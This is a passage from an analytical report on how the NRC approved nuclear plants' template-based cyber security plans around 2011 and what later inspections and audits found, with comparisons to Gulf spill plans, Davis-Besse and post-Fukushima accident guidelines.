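On October 21, 2010, almost three months after Entergy applied, the Commission decided to extend its cyber rule beyond the reactor systems. The decision covers "balance of plant" systems, such as the turbine and the pumps that supply water to make steam, if they have a "nexus to radiological health and safety".

A plant can't easily decide what to protect from the word "nexus", so the staff turned it into a more practical test. A system meets the test if it could directly or indirectly affect reactivity, which determines whether the reactor's chain reaction speeds up or slows down. A feedwater pump can meet it because sending more water to the steam generators cools the water around the reactor core, which can speed up the reaction.

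Entergy added these systems in its April 2011 supplement. The staff wrote that the company had "clarified" its original submission, although the supplement extended the plan to more equipment. They described the plan "as originally submitted" as comparable to NEI's template. This was correct, but the template dated from April 2010 and the Commission had since changed what the rule meant, so a plan could match the template and still leave out systems that the NRC expected a licensee to protect.

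The staff dealt with this by asking for more than the template contained. They could do so because the rule took precedence over the template and the applications were still under review. If the Commission had decided a year later, plans that were already approved would have had the same gap.

### An error in the template

Entergy had copied NEI's section on records. It committed to keep superseded portions of certain records for at least three years and audit records for at least 12 months. The staff concluded that NEI's guidance "did not fully comply with the requirements" of the rule.

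In this one case, the plan fell short of the rule because it matched NEI's text. That text had been through NEI's drafting, the NRC's many questions in early 2010 and an endorsement whose only exception was the definition of "cyber attack". If the staff had only checked whether Entergy's words agreed with NEI's, they would have missed the problem.

The staff raised the issue with licensees as a group, since everyone who had used the template had the same problem. NEI drafted replacement wording and sent it to the NRC on February 28, 2011. The NRC replied the next day that it had "no technical objection". The quick reply suggests that the two had already discussed the wording. The new text commits licensees to keep all the records that the rule requires until the Commission terminates the license, and any superseded portions for at least three years. It also gives examples of these records.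 Entergy adopted the wording on April 4, and the other four licensees whose evaluations are compared below did so between March 30 and April 5.

The difference could matter if an intruder entered a plant's network and waited two years before doing anything visible. Under the original text, the plant could already have discarded the audit records that showed how the intruder got in. The staff similarly wrote that complete records would let inspectors evaluate incidents and help the licensee detect and respond to attacks.

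The staff found the corrected section comparable to the NRC's own guide "without deviation", and also listed it as a difference from NEI's template. Comparing the guide and the template closely in 2010 might therefore have exposed the error before anyone copied it. The staff don't explain how they noticed it.

Every licensee that copied the section had the defect, and one letter from NEI gave them all a way to fix it. The mistake was also fairly low-risk, because a missing record causes harm only when somebody needs it.

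### Five evaluations side by side

The Palisades evaluation is easier to interpret beside others from the same weeks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Cooper Nuclear Station* (2011), on a plant in Nebraska, and the documents on NextEra's three plants bring the total to five. All of them have the same 21 sections on the plan's content, in the same order:

| Plant | Approved in 2011 | Sections, out of 21, with a finding of no deviation | Assurance in the overall finding | Includes "upon successful implementation"? |
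|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Beach | July 21 | 14 | Reasonable | Yes |
| Cooper | July 27 | 21 | High | Yes |
| Palisades | July 28 | 18 | High | Yes |
| Duane Arnold | July 29 | 14 | High | Yes |
| Seabrook | August 23 | 13 | High | No |

Much of the wording is identical, apart from small changes such as "finds" for "concludes". All five list the same three differences from the template: the systems the Commission added in October 2010, the corrected text on records, and the revised schedule.

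The third column doesn't measure how closely each plan followed the standard. Point Beach, Duane Arnold and Seabrook lack the finding in the same seven sections, including the ones on training and on identifying critical assets. The staff still call the plans comparable to the guide in those sections and describe no differences. The most likely explanation is that the evaluations for NextEra's plants were based on a shared draft that happened to omit the phrase. The Point Beach evaluation has 14 findings and the Cooper evaluation has 21, although the same staff member was the principal contributor to both.

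The staff's evaluation for Cooper also contains a plainer sign of copying. The staff conclude that operation of "the Columbia Generating Station", a different plant in Washington state, will not harm the country's security once the licensee has carried out its programme. In a second inconsistency, they write at the start of the technical part that the plan conformed to NEI's template, without mentioning exceptions, but near the end they list three differences and refer to a table of others.

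These mistakes don't show that anyone approved a bad plan. If five licensees copy one template, the staff should reach nearly the same findings about all five, and it would be strange to write each set of findings from scratch. The NRC also wanted consistency, and in June 2011 the staff asked Point Beach's owner to change a proposed license condition so that all licensees would have similar language.

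Passages that appear in only one evaluation are better evidence that a reviewer thought hard about a particular plant than sentences that appear in every evaluation. At Palisades, the staff quoted particular bullet points on page 12 of the plan and asked what they meant. At Seabrook, they explained the conditions on which they accepted a firewall. Both passages concern the licensee's description of its own network, where the template leaves the most for a plant to write.

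### What the public cannot see

Entergy's application consisted of five letters, including supplements, and the NRC withheld parts of four of them as security-sensitive. Publishing a description of which barriers protect which equipment would help an attacker.

Some of the evidence about deviations is also secret. The staff say their list of differences is "in addition to the table of deviations" in an enclosure to Entergy's plan, but they don't reproduce that table. The six departures described here are therefore the ones the staff chose to discuss, and the public can't tell how many others there are, how important they are, or what reasons the company gave for them. For Cooper, the staff also refer to a table without reproducing it, and for Seabrook and Duane Arnold they refer to a separate section of clarifications.

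Outsiders had little part in the review. In December 2010, the NRC published a notice of the Palisades request, with its preliminary view that the change involved no significant hazards. It received no public comments, and the Michigan state official it consulted had none either. Part of the plan was secret, which may have limited what outsiders could usefully say.

As a result, the public can follow the staff's reasoning but can't repeat the comparison, and has to rely on the staff's report that a section matched the standard.

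### From "describes" to "provides high assurance"

The staff's conclusions are stronger in the summary of the Palisades evaluation than in its individual sections. In the sections, they find that the plan "adequately describes" subjects such as training, monitoring and incident response. In the summary, they find that Entergy's cyber security program "provides high assurance" that the plant's systems are adequately protected against attacks up to the design basis threat. They add that "upon successful implementation of this program" operating the plant will not be "inimical to the common defense and security", a legal phrase that roughly means harmful to the country's security.

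A plan is a document, and a program consists of people, equipment and routines. To get from an adequate description to a protected plant, one has to accept several claims, and the support for them varies:

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The plan matches the template, apart from the declared and listed differences | The staff's comparison of the texts |
| The template is as good as the NRC's guide | The 2010 endorsement, and the staff's view that both have the same approach and controls |
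| A plant that follows the guide will be well protected | The guide's basis in federal security publications, whose threats and countermeasures the staff call "well-understood" |
| Entergy will do what the plan describes, and do it well | The license condition, the approved schedule and later inspections |

The review tested the first claim, but the staff took the second and third mostly from earlier work. The records error had just shown that an endorsed template could fall short of the rule, although the staff found that error and had it corrected.

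There was little evidence yet for the fourth claim. The first milestones in Entergy's April 2011 schedule were to set up the assessment team and identify the plant's critical assets. Until the team had a list of assets, nobody could judge whether it had chosen suitable controls for them.

Suppose the team later overlooked an old maintenance laptop that technicians connect to a safety system. The finding that the program provides high assurance would then be wrong, or at least much less well supported, even though the finding that the plan "adequately describes the process to identify" critical assets would still be correct.

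Licensees had agreed to run cyber security programmes under NEI's earlier guide by 2008, and some of that work presumably protected Palisades already. But the staff cite no results from it, and their evaluation contains no barrier tests, inspection findings or examples of controls that Entergy had applied to particular devices.

The finding of high assurance has no condition attached. "Provides" could still reasonably mean "will provide, once Entergy has carried out the plan", and the words "upon successful implementation" support that reading, but they come in a separate sentence and apply to the finding about national security. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Seabrook evaluation omits the phrase, and the staff go directly from high assurance to calling the plan acceptable. The omission probably had no practical effect, because Seabrook's license also requires the company to carry out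 its plan.

The staff's decision to approve the plan is easier to defend than the wording of their conclusion. A regulator has to approve a plan before it can hold anyone to it, so it can't wait for results that depend on the approval. On the evidence they had, the staff could reasonably conclude that the plan would meet the rule if Entergy carried it out competently. But "high assurance" that the systems "are adequately protected" is a claim about the plant itself, which the staff had not examined in this review.

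The different wording in the Point Beach evaluation suggests that the staff described the strength of the assurance in set phrases rather than measuring it. The staff found that the program provides "reasonable assurance", although the rule requires high assurance and the same document quotes the requirement correctly. This was probably a slip, since "reasonable assurance" is the NRC's usual expression in licensing decisions and appears elsewhere in the approval. Five officials, including one from the NRC's legal office, signed off on the package without correcting the weaker phrase. If the staff had measured how much assurance each program gave, somebody would probably have noticed that Point Beach had fallen below the legal requirement.

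## What approval requires of the operator, and what inspectors found

When the NRC approved the Palisades plan on July 28, 2011, it added two sentences to the plant's license. One requires Entergy to "fully implement and maintain in effect all provisions" of the plan, and the other records which amendment approved it. The license already contained almost the same condition for the plant's fire protection programme and its physical security plans.

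The condition required Entergy to put the plan into practice and keep it in effect. Because the condition covers "all provisions", a skipped review of user accounts and a missing firewall both violate the license, although the NRC would presumably treat the missing firewall as more serious.

The condition also covers later changes to the plan. The licensee must follow the current version, including any parts that NRC staff did not review before they took effect.

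### Changing an approved plan

Section 50.54(p) of the NRC's regulations lets a licensee make some changes to its plan without the NRC's prior approval. For other changes, the licensee must apply for a license amendment under section 50.90.

| Change | Section | When the NRC is involved |
|---|---|---|
| A change to the plan that does not reduce its "safeguards effectiveness" | 50.54(p) | Afterwards, when the licensee reports the change |
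| A change to the plan that does reduce it | 50.90 | Before the change |
| Any change to the approved schedule | 50.90 | Before the change |

"Safeguards effectiveness" is roughly how well the plan protects the plant, and the licensee judges this first. A licensee can safely rename a job in its plan, but it would probably need an amendment to replace a one-way data diode with an ordinary firewall.

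Other cases are harder to judge. Under the original template from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), a licensee could replace a listed control only with an alternative that protected the asset at least as well. NEI published new wording in 2017, quoted in its *Evaluating and Documenting Use of Alternative Cyber Security Controls / Countermeasures* (2018), that requires a licensee to confirm that the alternative will "mitigate the threat/attack vector" that the original control addressed. This test looks easier to pass, because an alternative could mitigate a threat less fully than the original control did. NEI presented the change as bringing the template into line with section 50.54(p), but a licensee that adopted the new wording without prior approval had to be satisfied that doing so did not make its plan less effective.

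Licensees had no such freedom over the milestone dates in their cyber security schedules. Nuclear companies often make "regulatory commitments", written promises to the NRC that they can later revise under their own procedures, but the NRC refused to treat the milestone dates this way. The amendment that Chawla sent to Entergy makes the intermediate and final dates binding, and any change to them requires prior approval. Entergy therefore had to apply again in December 2013 to change its date for full implementation. The work was much larger than the industry had expected, so a company that controlled its own deadline would have had good reasons to keep postponing it.

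### The first seven milestones

*U.S. Cyber Security Experiences*, Beardsley's 2020 conference paper about the NRC's programme, explains that the agency and licensees agreed to divide the work into two steps. Licensees would first deal with the most serious threats through seven interim milestones due by the end of 2012. They would then carry out the rest of the plan, a step that became known as Milestone 8.

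NRC inspectors checked the interim milestones between 2013 and 2015. According to the NRC's *Cybersecurity* (2026), the current inspection procedure, they verified that each licensee had:

- set up a qualified assessment team
- identified its critical systems and critical digital assets
- separated the more protected levels of its network from the less protected ones
- controlled portable media and mobile devices, such as USB drives and laptops
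- extended its programme against insider threats to people who work with these assets
- applied security controls to the most important assets

The inspectors found deficiencies, and the NRC ran a second round of inspections to confirm that licensees had corrected them. The agency's short history of the programme doesn't give the number of deficiencies. The NRC's Inspector General, who audits the agency independently, reviewed this phase in 2014 and made no recommendations.

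### Far more assets than the template assumed

When plants listed their critical digital assets, they found hundreds or thousands instead of the "small handfuls" expected when the template was written. The template lists 147 controls, so a plant with 1,000 assets would have had to make and record 147,000 decisions. Some of the assets could not directly affect safety, security or emergency response even if an attacker took them over.

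NEI 13-10 reduces this work by sorting assets according to the harm an attacker could do with them. Revision 5, the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Cyber Security Control Assessments* (2017), has four categories:

| Category | What belongs in it |
|---|---|
| Emergency preparedness | Assets that only support emergency preparedness, where the plant has an independent way to do the same job |
| Balance of plant | Assets outside the reactor systems that could cause an unplanned shutdown or disturbance but could not harm safety systems |
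| Indirect | Assets whose compromise the plant could detect and make up for before it harmed a safety or security function |
| Direct | Everything else |

The plant still has to address the full set of controls for direct assets. For other assets, it can use a much shorter baseline list, with some additions for equipment that could trip the reactor.

To class an asset as indirect, the licensee has to show that its staff would have enough time to respond. Suppose a digital controller runs a fan that cools a room, and safety equipment in the room would overheat four hours after the fan stopped. The licensee would have to document the four-hour limit, how its staff would notice the problem, what they would do, and why they would finish in time. It can't cite a second fan instead, because redundancy doesn't count under the guide.

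Beardsley reports that most critical assets ended up in the indirect category, where they needed only about 10% of the controls. For a typical device, that would be about 15 controls instead of 147.

NEI justified the shorter list using the part of the plan that allows alternatives. It argued that an asset's low importance and the baseline controls together provide protection equal to the full set of technical controls. This is hard to accept for the device itself, since fewer controls are usually easier for an attacker to get past. It is more convincing for the plant as a whole, because weaker protection for a device that can do little harm may barely change the overall risk.

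The argument depends on putting each asset in the right category, which is why the NRC objected in 2017 to the term "safety-related".

NEI 13-10 greatly reduced what "fully implement" required in practice, although the license condition stayed the same. Someone who read only the 2011 Palisades plan would probably overestimate how many controls the NRC later expected on most of the plant's devices.

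### Inspecting the whole programme

Most licensees finished Milestone 8 in 2017, about eight years after the NRC issued its cyber security rule. The NRC began inspecting the results that July. After two inspections it paused to work out with the industry what to change in the guidance and the inspection process. By March 2019 it had inspected 24 of 57 licensees, and it finished in 2021. Each inspection took two weeks on site.

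A team normally had two NRC inspectors and two technical contractors. They chose a sample of critical systems and assets and checked the controls on each by looking at the equipment, interviewing staff and reading the plant's own assessments. They also checked the barriers between network levels, but did not routinely review the logs of every barrier device.

Beardsley describes four recurring problems:

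- **Incomplete assessments:** many plants' assessments of their critical assets were incomplete or too vague to support the protections they had chosen.
- **Weak scanning stations:** plants scan USB drives and similar media at special kiosks, but the controls on the kiosks themselves were sometimes too weak to ensure that they worked.
- **Impractical intervals:** licensees found many of the time limits in their plans hard to meet, and each inspection team had to decide whether an alternative was acceptable.
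- **Vulnerability backlogs:** licensees had promised to assess known software flaws for every critical asset, and they had fallen behind.

Desk review can miss problems like the one with intervals. If staff can reach a device only when the reactor is shut down, a promise to check it every month is unrealistic. An NRC reviewer could correctly conclude that a plan "adequately describes" the check without noticing this. The power company employees who wrote for NEI evidently didn't notice it either.

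The NRC and the industry dealt with most of these problems by writing more guidance to supplement the template. For example, they agreed on a table of acceptable intervals and a way to decide which software flaws to assess first.

By early 2020, the NRC had completed about 70% of the inspections and rated every finding as having very low safety significance. This is the agency's own rating, but it suggests that inspectors found few plants that were largely unprotected.

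### Failed protection or poor paperwork?

A licensee's records of why it used an alternative control stay at the plant, so inspectors were often the first outsiders to read them.

During the first inspections, in 2017 and 2018, some records had too little detail for an independent reader to conclude that the alternative dealt with the threat the original control was meant to stop. The Nuclear Energy Institute acknowledged that this made it harder for inspectors to tell whether a plant had failed to protect a device or had only failed to explain its protection.

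Suppose the template requires antivirus software on a controller that can't run it. The plant locks the controller in a cabinet and writes "physical protection provided" in its records. If nobody can connect a USB drive or cable to the controller without opening the cabinet, the lock may protect it well. But malicious software could still reach it from another room through a network cable. The inspector can't tell from the record whether the plant's team considered that route.

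In its 2018 guidance, NEI tells licensees to consider five ways an attacker could reach a device: physical access, the supply chain, portable media, a wired connection and a wireless connection. They must then identify the threats the original control addressed and explain how the alternative deals with each one. Plants could have used this method from the start, but NEI published it more than eight years after the template.

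Bad records may therefore explain some of the early findings. Those findings still matter, because an operator that can't explain its plant's protections may not notice when a later change to the equipment stops them from working.

### The 2019 audit and the offer of testing

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Cyber Security Inspections at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) examined the inspections while they were still under way. The auditors interviewed NRC staff, licensees and NEI, analysed staffing and inspection data, and watched inspection teams work at three plants. They concluded that the inspections generally provided reasonable assurance that licensees protected their systems adequately.

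They also found that the inspections were "largely programmatic and compliance based". Inspectors mostly checked whether a plant had set up the parts of its programme and whether those parts worked together. The NRC had not chosen any performance measures, such as how quickly a plant fixes software flaws.

The method was also expensive and hard to plan. Of 18 inspections completed in 2018, none fell within the NRC's estimated range of hours. Two-thirds took longer, four of them by over 30%.

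The auditors recommended that the NRC plan for gaps in its inspectors' skills and adopt suitable performance measures that licensees could use to show that their programmes remained effective. Managers broadly agreed.

In September 2021 the NRC issued a new inspection procedure that lets licensees use performance measures and performance testing. Gavrilas (2021), in *Staff Response Update to the Office of the Inspector General's Audit*, asked the Inspector General to treat the audit's second recommendation as closed on that basis.

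In the current version, a licensee has two voluntary options. It can run a simulated cyberattack on a virtual copy of its network while the NRC watches. Inspectors have to decide whether the copy reasonably matches the real network and whether the attack is realistic. If the test goes well, they can treat several parts of the inspection as complete and cut the planned time from about 70 hours to 45. The licensee can also report figures such as the number of unauthorized portable devices connected to critical assets.

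Testing of this kind could show whether the defences stop an attack, which a comparison of documents can't. The NRC already requires something similar for physical security. According to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program*, mock attackers took part in 38 exercises at nuclear facilities in 2024. The defenders were effective in 34, and the other four could not be judged because of anomalies. For cyber security, the NRC has let each licensee decide whether to run a test, and it does not say how many have done so.

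Performance testing also reduces the information available to the public. When a licensee finds problems during a performance test, inspectors do not record them in the inspection report, because the NRC regards the test as part of the licensee's normal self-monitoring. Leaving these problems out gives licensees less reason to design an easy test. But if many licensees choose testing, the number of published findings could fall without any improvement in security.

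### The regular inspections since 2022

In 2022 the NRC added cyber security to its regular inspections of operating reactors. At first it inspected each plant every two years, and by the end of 2025 it had completed two full cycles.

Inspectors start preparing about four months before the visit by asking the licensee for general information about its programme. They use the answers to choose systems to examine and then ask for details about those systems. During the week on site, they look at equipment, interview staff and discuss possible problems with the licensee.

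Under the current procedure, inspectors choose three critical systems: one that performs a safety function, one the NRC classes as "important to safety", and one for security. They can compare candidates using an estimate of how much a component's failure would raise the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. The NRC treats an increase of more than one in a million as significant.

The main checks fall into three groups:

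| Area | Examples of what inspectors verify |
|---|---|
| Monitoring | The licensee confirms that controls are still in place, evaluates whether they work, and assesses new software flaws |
| Defences | Network barriers, access controls and restrictions on portable media match the plan |
| Changes | The licensee assesses the security effects before it modifies an asset, and checks equipment from suppliers |

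Inspectors are supposed to establish both that the licensee follows its plan and that systems are "adequately protected". But most of their detailed instructions refer them back to the plan, NEI's template or the NRC's guide, so they too could easily miss a weakness in the template.

The procedure also affects how to read the finding of "high assurance" at Palisades. The NRC uses the phrase in line with an October 2016 Commission policy that treats it as equivalent to "reasonable assurance of adequate protection". If the phrases are equivalent, the weaker-looking wording in the Point Beach evaluation did not set a lower requirement, although staff could not have relied on this policy in 2011.

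### 339 deficiencies

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cybersecurity Inspection Program*, published on June 4, 2026, gives the best public count of the deficiencies inspectors found. Between January 2022 and September 2025, they identified 339 performance deficiencies involving 73 controls in NEI's template. A performance deficiency is a licensee's failure to meet a requirement, or a standard it set for itself, when it could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the failure.

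The auditors examined 109 initial information requests for these inspections, so the total averages roughly three deficiencies per inspection. The deficiencies involved about half of the template's 147 controls. All the operating plants had approved plans, and 54 of the 55 had based theirs on NEI's template.

These figures are strong evidence that a plan can match its reference standard while the plant fails to follow it. The auditors reported that new issues kept emerging at each site, so the problem doesn't seem to come from one badly written control or a few careless companies. But they also reported that the number of findings had fallen since 2022.

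The figures say much less about how exposed the plants were. The audit gives no severity ratings, so the 339 could include both trivial and serious failures. The NRC's annual report for 2024 partly fills this gap:

| Security inspections at power plants, 2024 | Inspections completed | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber security | 27 | 56 |
| Access control | 57 | 13 |
| Force-on-force (mock attacks) | 19 | 10 |
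| Equipment performance, testing and maintenance | 34 | 10 |
| All other areas | 148 | 32 |
| Total | 285 | 121 |

Fewer than a tenth of the inspections covered cyber security, but they produced 56 of the 121 findings, nearly half. The NRC rated 119 of the 121 findings as having very low security significance. It doesn't break the ratings down by area, but at most two of the cyber findings could have been more serious.

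The NRC rates most findings by colour: green means very low significance, white low to moderate, yellow substantial and red high. Once a licensee corrects a green finding, the agency takes no further action. For security findings above green, it discloses that one exists but withholds the exact colour so that attackers don't learn which plants have serious weaknesses.

Given the low ratings, inspectors probably didn't often find a way for an attacker to cause a radiation release. A plant has several layers of protection, so one missing control on one device may not help an attacker much. But inspectors could miss a serious weakness, because they examine only a few systems at plants that may have thousands of critical assets, and they normally don't try to break in.

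The NRC also withholds the details of findings, so outsiders can't check whether "very low" is a fair description. The annual totals don't show how well Entergy carried out the Palisades plan, because they don't name plants. Palisades has since stopped operating, and its new licensee, Holtec, asked the NRC in September 2023 for permission to restart it.

### Disagreements about what a control requires

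From May 2025 to February 2026, the Inspector General's staff interviewed NRC staff and contractors, surveyed licensees, and analysed findings, information requests and time records. They also followed an inspection of the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania from planning to final report.

They concluded that the inspection programme was "fundamentally robust and adaptive". By "robust" they meant that the NRC had qualified inspectors, efficient and effective processes and enough resources. This conclusion doesn't mean that the plants themselves were secure.

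Their most important criticism for anyone relying on templates is that NEI's template and the NRC's guide are "high-level documents" that list controls without detailing how far a licensee has to go in applying each one, or how an inspector should decide whether it works. The NRC had issued no further guidance on these questions, so licensees learned what the agency expected through undocumented conversations during inspections and conferences.

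Some licensees told the auditors that unclear guidance and inconsistent inspectors had caused many of the findings. Licensees have an interest in blaming the rules, but other evidence supports their claim. At Beaver Valley, the auditors saw the inspection team and the licensee disagree about how to evaluate particular controls. Inspectors also asked for more examples of past decisions.

So some of the 339 deficiencies may reflect disagreements about what the plan required. A reviewer in 2011 could approve a sentence about a control because the sentence matched the template, without settling exactly what it meant. Years later, the inspector and the licensee had to settle its meaning to determine whether there was a violation.

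The NRC tries to make inspectors consistent. After every cyber inspection it holds a Cyber Security Issues Forum, where headquarters staff, the inspection team and managers from the other regions discuss the findings. They can change how serious a finding is rated or drop it. But the inspection procedure doesn't explain this process well, so a licensee may not understand why a finding changed.

The auditors also found that the NRC sent 64% of the initial information requests later than its 120-day standard, and that 13 requests gave licensees 20 days or less to reply. Nine of the 11 licensees that answered the survey question said these requests included unnecessary or repeated material. The agency had 24 qualified cyber inspectors, eight of them with less than a year's experience. Its contract provided for quarterly training sessions, but the agency had not asked the contractor to develop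 them.

The audit contains nine recommendations. The first is to issue guidance on how licensees should apply controls and how to judge whether the controls work. Others concern training, information requests and the issues forum, and four deal with how staff record their hours. The NRC made no formal comments and waived the closing meeting, so the audit doesn't show whether it agrees that its guidance is unclear. The Inspector General asked the agency to report within 30 days on what it had done or planned to do.

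### Fewer and smaller inspections

The NRC was reducing its inspections during the audit. An executive order of May 2025 directed it to cut unnecessary regulatory burdens, and from July it carried out cyber inspections at the minimum level its procedures allow. From 2026 it inspects each plant every three years instead of every two, which cuts the number of inspections a year from 27 to 19. Each team has one contractor instead of two.

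There is a reasonable case for inspecting less often. Inspectors told the auditors that most plants' programmes had not changed significantly since the full inspections ended in 2021, and nearly all recent security findings were minor. Repeating the same broad review every two years may not be the best use of a small group of specialists. But the auditors warned that with longer gaps between inspections, inspectors' knowledge may fade and each visit will involve more documents.

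In the minimum inspection, inspectors no longer have to check a plant's response to cyber incidents, its staff training or whether its assessment team works as the plan describes. They also don't have to check whether the licensee's changes to its plan under section 50.54(p) made it less effective. A team can still examine these subjects after consulting its branch chief, and the NRC has a separate inspection for changes to security plans, which produced five findings in 2024. But a licensee that weakens its cyber security plan by mistake could now go through a full cyber inspection without inspectors checking the change.

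## Accepted plans that did not match practice

Inspectors rated nearly all the problems they found in nuclear plants' cyber security programmes as minor. But the NRC and other regulators have also accepted plans that differed more from what the operator did or could do. Three US cases are well documented: the oil industry's spill plans for the Gulf of Mexico, a corrosion programme at a reactor in Ohio, and nuclear plants' guidelines for the most severe accidents.

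### Five spill plans for the Gulf of Mexico

On April 20, 2010, a BP deepwater well blew out. The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers, and the oil spill became the largest in US history.

BP, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell each had a plan for responding to a spill in the Gulf. The Press Herald, a newspaper in Maine, reported that each company had submitted more than 500 pages with its applications to drill deepwater wells, and that the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which then regulated offshore drilling, approved every plan.

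The official standard was a set of federal regulations and MMS guidelines. Eight weeks after the blowout, ExxonMobil's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, testified at a House Committee on Energy and Commerce hearing that regulation prescribed much of what went into the plans, including the models for projecting how a spill would spread (*Drilling Down on America's Energy Future*, 2010).

The companies also had something close to a template. One contractor, the Response Group, wrote all five plans and called them "cookie cutter" plans, according to *Opening Statement of Rep. Henry A. Waxman* (Waxman, 2010). Waxman chaired the committee, whose staff had compared the plans. Edward Markey, who chaired the hearing, put the overlap at 90 percent but didn't explain how it was measured. Four of the plans discussed protecting walruses, which according to Markey had not lived in the Gulf for three million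 years. Three listed a phone number for a wildlife expert who had died in 2005, four years before the companies filed the plans.

The passage on stopping an underwater blowout mattered more. BP wrote that if it could not control the source, it would activate its response plan and "assemble a team of technical experts to respond to the situation". ExxonMobil's sentence was the same except for the company's name, and Waxman found the same provision in the Chevron and ConocoPhillips plans.

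BP did assemble a team of experts, but the staff of the presidential commission that investigated the spill found that, apart from drilling a relief well, which is slow, BP "had no available, tested technique to stop a deepwater blowout". Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010), a post on an environmental law blog, quotes this and other findings. The rig's owner took nearly ten days to recognise a problem with the plumbing of the blowout preventer, the device that was supposed to seal the well. The MMS had at most four or five employees in Houston trying to oversee the work.

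BP also claimed that it could handle a spill of 250,000 barrels a day, Chevron and Shell more than 200,000, and ExxonMobil more than 150,000. At the time of the hearing, the well was leaking perhaps 40,000 barrels a day and BP was capturing about 15,000. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because BP was capturing that oil at the well, while the plans presumably also counted equipment for removing oil from the surface. Still, if BP could handle 250,000 barrels a day, it should have coped much better with 40,000.

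BP's plans evidently conformed well enough for the MMS to approve them, but they were inadequate. BP could have carried out every measure they listed for blowouts and the oil would have kept flowing, because none of those measures worked.

Tillerson had a reasonable answer to the complaint about copying. He said the companies' plans look alike because they share boats, booms and skimmers and "call upon the same resources". He thought the industry should have one unified plan. Companies that would use the same equipment have no need to describe it differently, and the committee's own evidence shows that all five relied on the same equipment contractor and the same 22,000 gallons of dispersant stored in Kiln, Mississippi.

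The references to walruses are harder to defend, and Tillerson called them an embarrassment. They were harmless in themselves, but they suggest that nobody at four companies or at the MMS had read that section with the Gulf of Mexico in mind. The companies and the MMS may also have read the section on blowouts without thinking about the Gulf.

### Boric acid at Davis-Besse

Many reactors use cooling water containing boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. When the water leaks and evaporates, it leaves the acid behind, and under some conditions the acid eats through carbon steel. In 1988 the NRC wrote to the operators of these plants about the need for a programme to control this corrosion. The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio put its procedure into effect in September 1989.

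The NRC then audited the programmes at ten plants. It rated two "good" and eight, including Davis-Besse's, "satisfactory". According to the NRC's later investigation of itself, the *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, the auditors toured the areas they could get into but mostly read programme documents and talked to staff. They recommended that Davis-Besse train the people who looked for leaks and keep formal records of their inspections. The NRC never checked whether the plant did either, and the company could later find no evidence that it had.

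In 1991 the NRC issued an inspection procedure for these programmes. Inspectors were to verify that a plant had a programme, that its written guidance was adequate and that staff were carrying it out. The procedure was well designed, but inspectors never used it at Davis-Besse, and the NRC cancelled it in 2001 because inspectors had seldom used it anywhere.

Meanwhile the programmes had become more important. By 1993 the industry knew that the nozzles passing through the head, the top of a reactor vessel, could crack and leak boric acid onto the steel. Groups of plant owners argued that this was not urgent because walkdowns to look for the acid would reveal any damage well before it threatened safety. The NRC agreed, so its confidence about the steel depended on each plant doing the walkdowns properly, which the agency had not verified.

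The company's procedure at Davis-Besse required staff to remove boric acid from the reactor head and evaluate the steel for corrosion. They left some of the acid there in 1996, 1998 and 2000, and did not always do the evaluation. In 1996 an engineer recorded that they could inspect only 50 to 60% of the head. On a videotape from 2000, the people inspecting the head sound astonished and talk about "mountains" and "piles" of boron.

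There were other signs of the leak. Boric acid fouled the containment building's air coolers, which staff cleaned 28 times between November 1998 and May 2001. As soon as one cleaning ended, an engineer would file the paperwork for the next. Boric acid and rust also clogged the filters of the radiation monitors meant to detect leaks. The company moved the monitors' sampling points to places where the filters clogged less often, which probably made the monitors less effective.

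In August 2001, after inspectors found serious cracks at another plant, the NRC asked operators of the most susceptible reactors to inspect their nozzles by December 31. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor in the spring. The NRC began drafting an order to shut the plant down. Then FirstEnergy sent more information about its past inspections and promised extra precautions, and the agency let the reactor run until February 16, 2002.

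NRC staff had asked questions about FirstEnergy's account, but they did not independently review the results of the earlier inspections. The task force later examined the same information and interpreted it differently from FirstEnergy. It concluded that if the staff had examined that information in the autumn of 2001, they might have realised that the plant was operating with leaking nozzles.

On March 5, 2002, workers discovered a cavity in the head. It covered 20 to 30 square inches and went through more than six inches of steel, down to a stainless steel lining. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, the lining was less than a third of an inch thick and was not designed to hold the reactor's pressure, and it had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking. If it had given way, cooling water would have escaped from the reactor, and backup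 systems would have had to prevent a meltdown.

This was mainly a failure of implementation, because staff did not follow their own procedure. But the procedure was also weak. Until recently it had not explicitly required anyone to inspect the head, and the company added the nozzle material to its list of principal leak locations only in May 2002, after the discovery. A careful reader could have noticed that omission in 1990 without visiting the plant.

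The NRC's high rating of FirstEnergy was also one reason the agency had so little evidence that the rating was wrong. GAO found that the NRC regarded the company as a "good performer" during the years when the steel was probably corroding, and so inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. In 1999 inspectors spent 1,422 hours on Davis-Besse, compared with an average of 2,558 at single-reactor sites in the region. The plant had only one resident inspector for about a year, partly because of vacancies.

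The task force made 51 recommendations, and a panel of senior managers endorsed 49 of them, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. One of the 51 was that the agency should verify what licensees actually do in response to its most important letters. The NRC was not satisfied until 2009 that FirstEnergy had dealt with the organisational problems behind the incident.

### Severe accident guidelines after Fukushima

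US nuclear plants have guidelines for what to do after fuel in the reactor begins to melt, when ordinary emergency procedures no longer work. The industry introduced them voluntarily in the 1990s. The NRC accepted the industry's commitment instead of writing a rule, so the standard was the industry's own description of what a plant should have.

After the meltdowns at Fukushima in March 2011, the NRC had its resident inspectors check the guidelines at every US plant. The inspectors found that every plant had them and about nine in ten trained staff on them. Only about six in ten practised using them in periodic drills, and only about four in ten included them in the regular reviews that keep a plant's procedures up to date.

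The last figure is probably the most worrying, because a plant's pumps, valves and wiring change over fifteen years. An operator in a dark control room could turn to an instruction for equipment that is no longer there.

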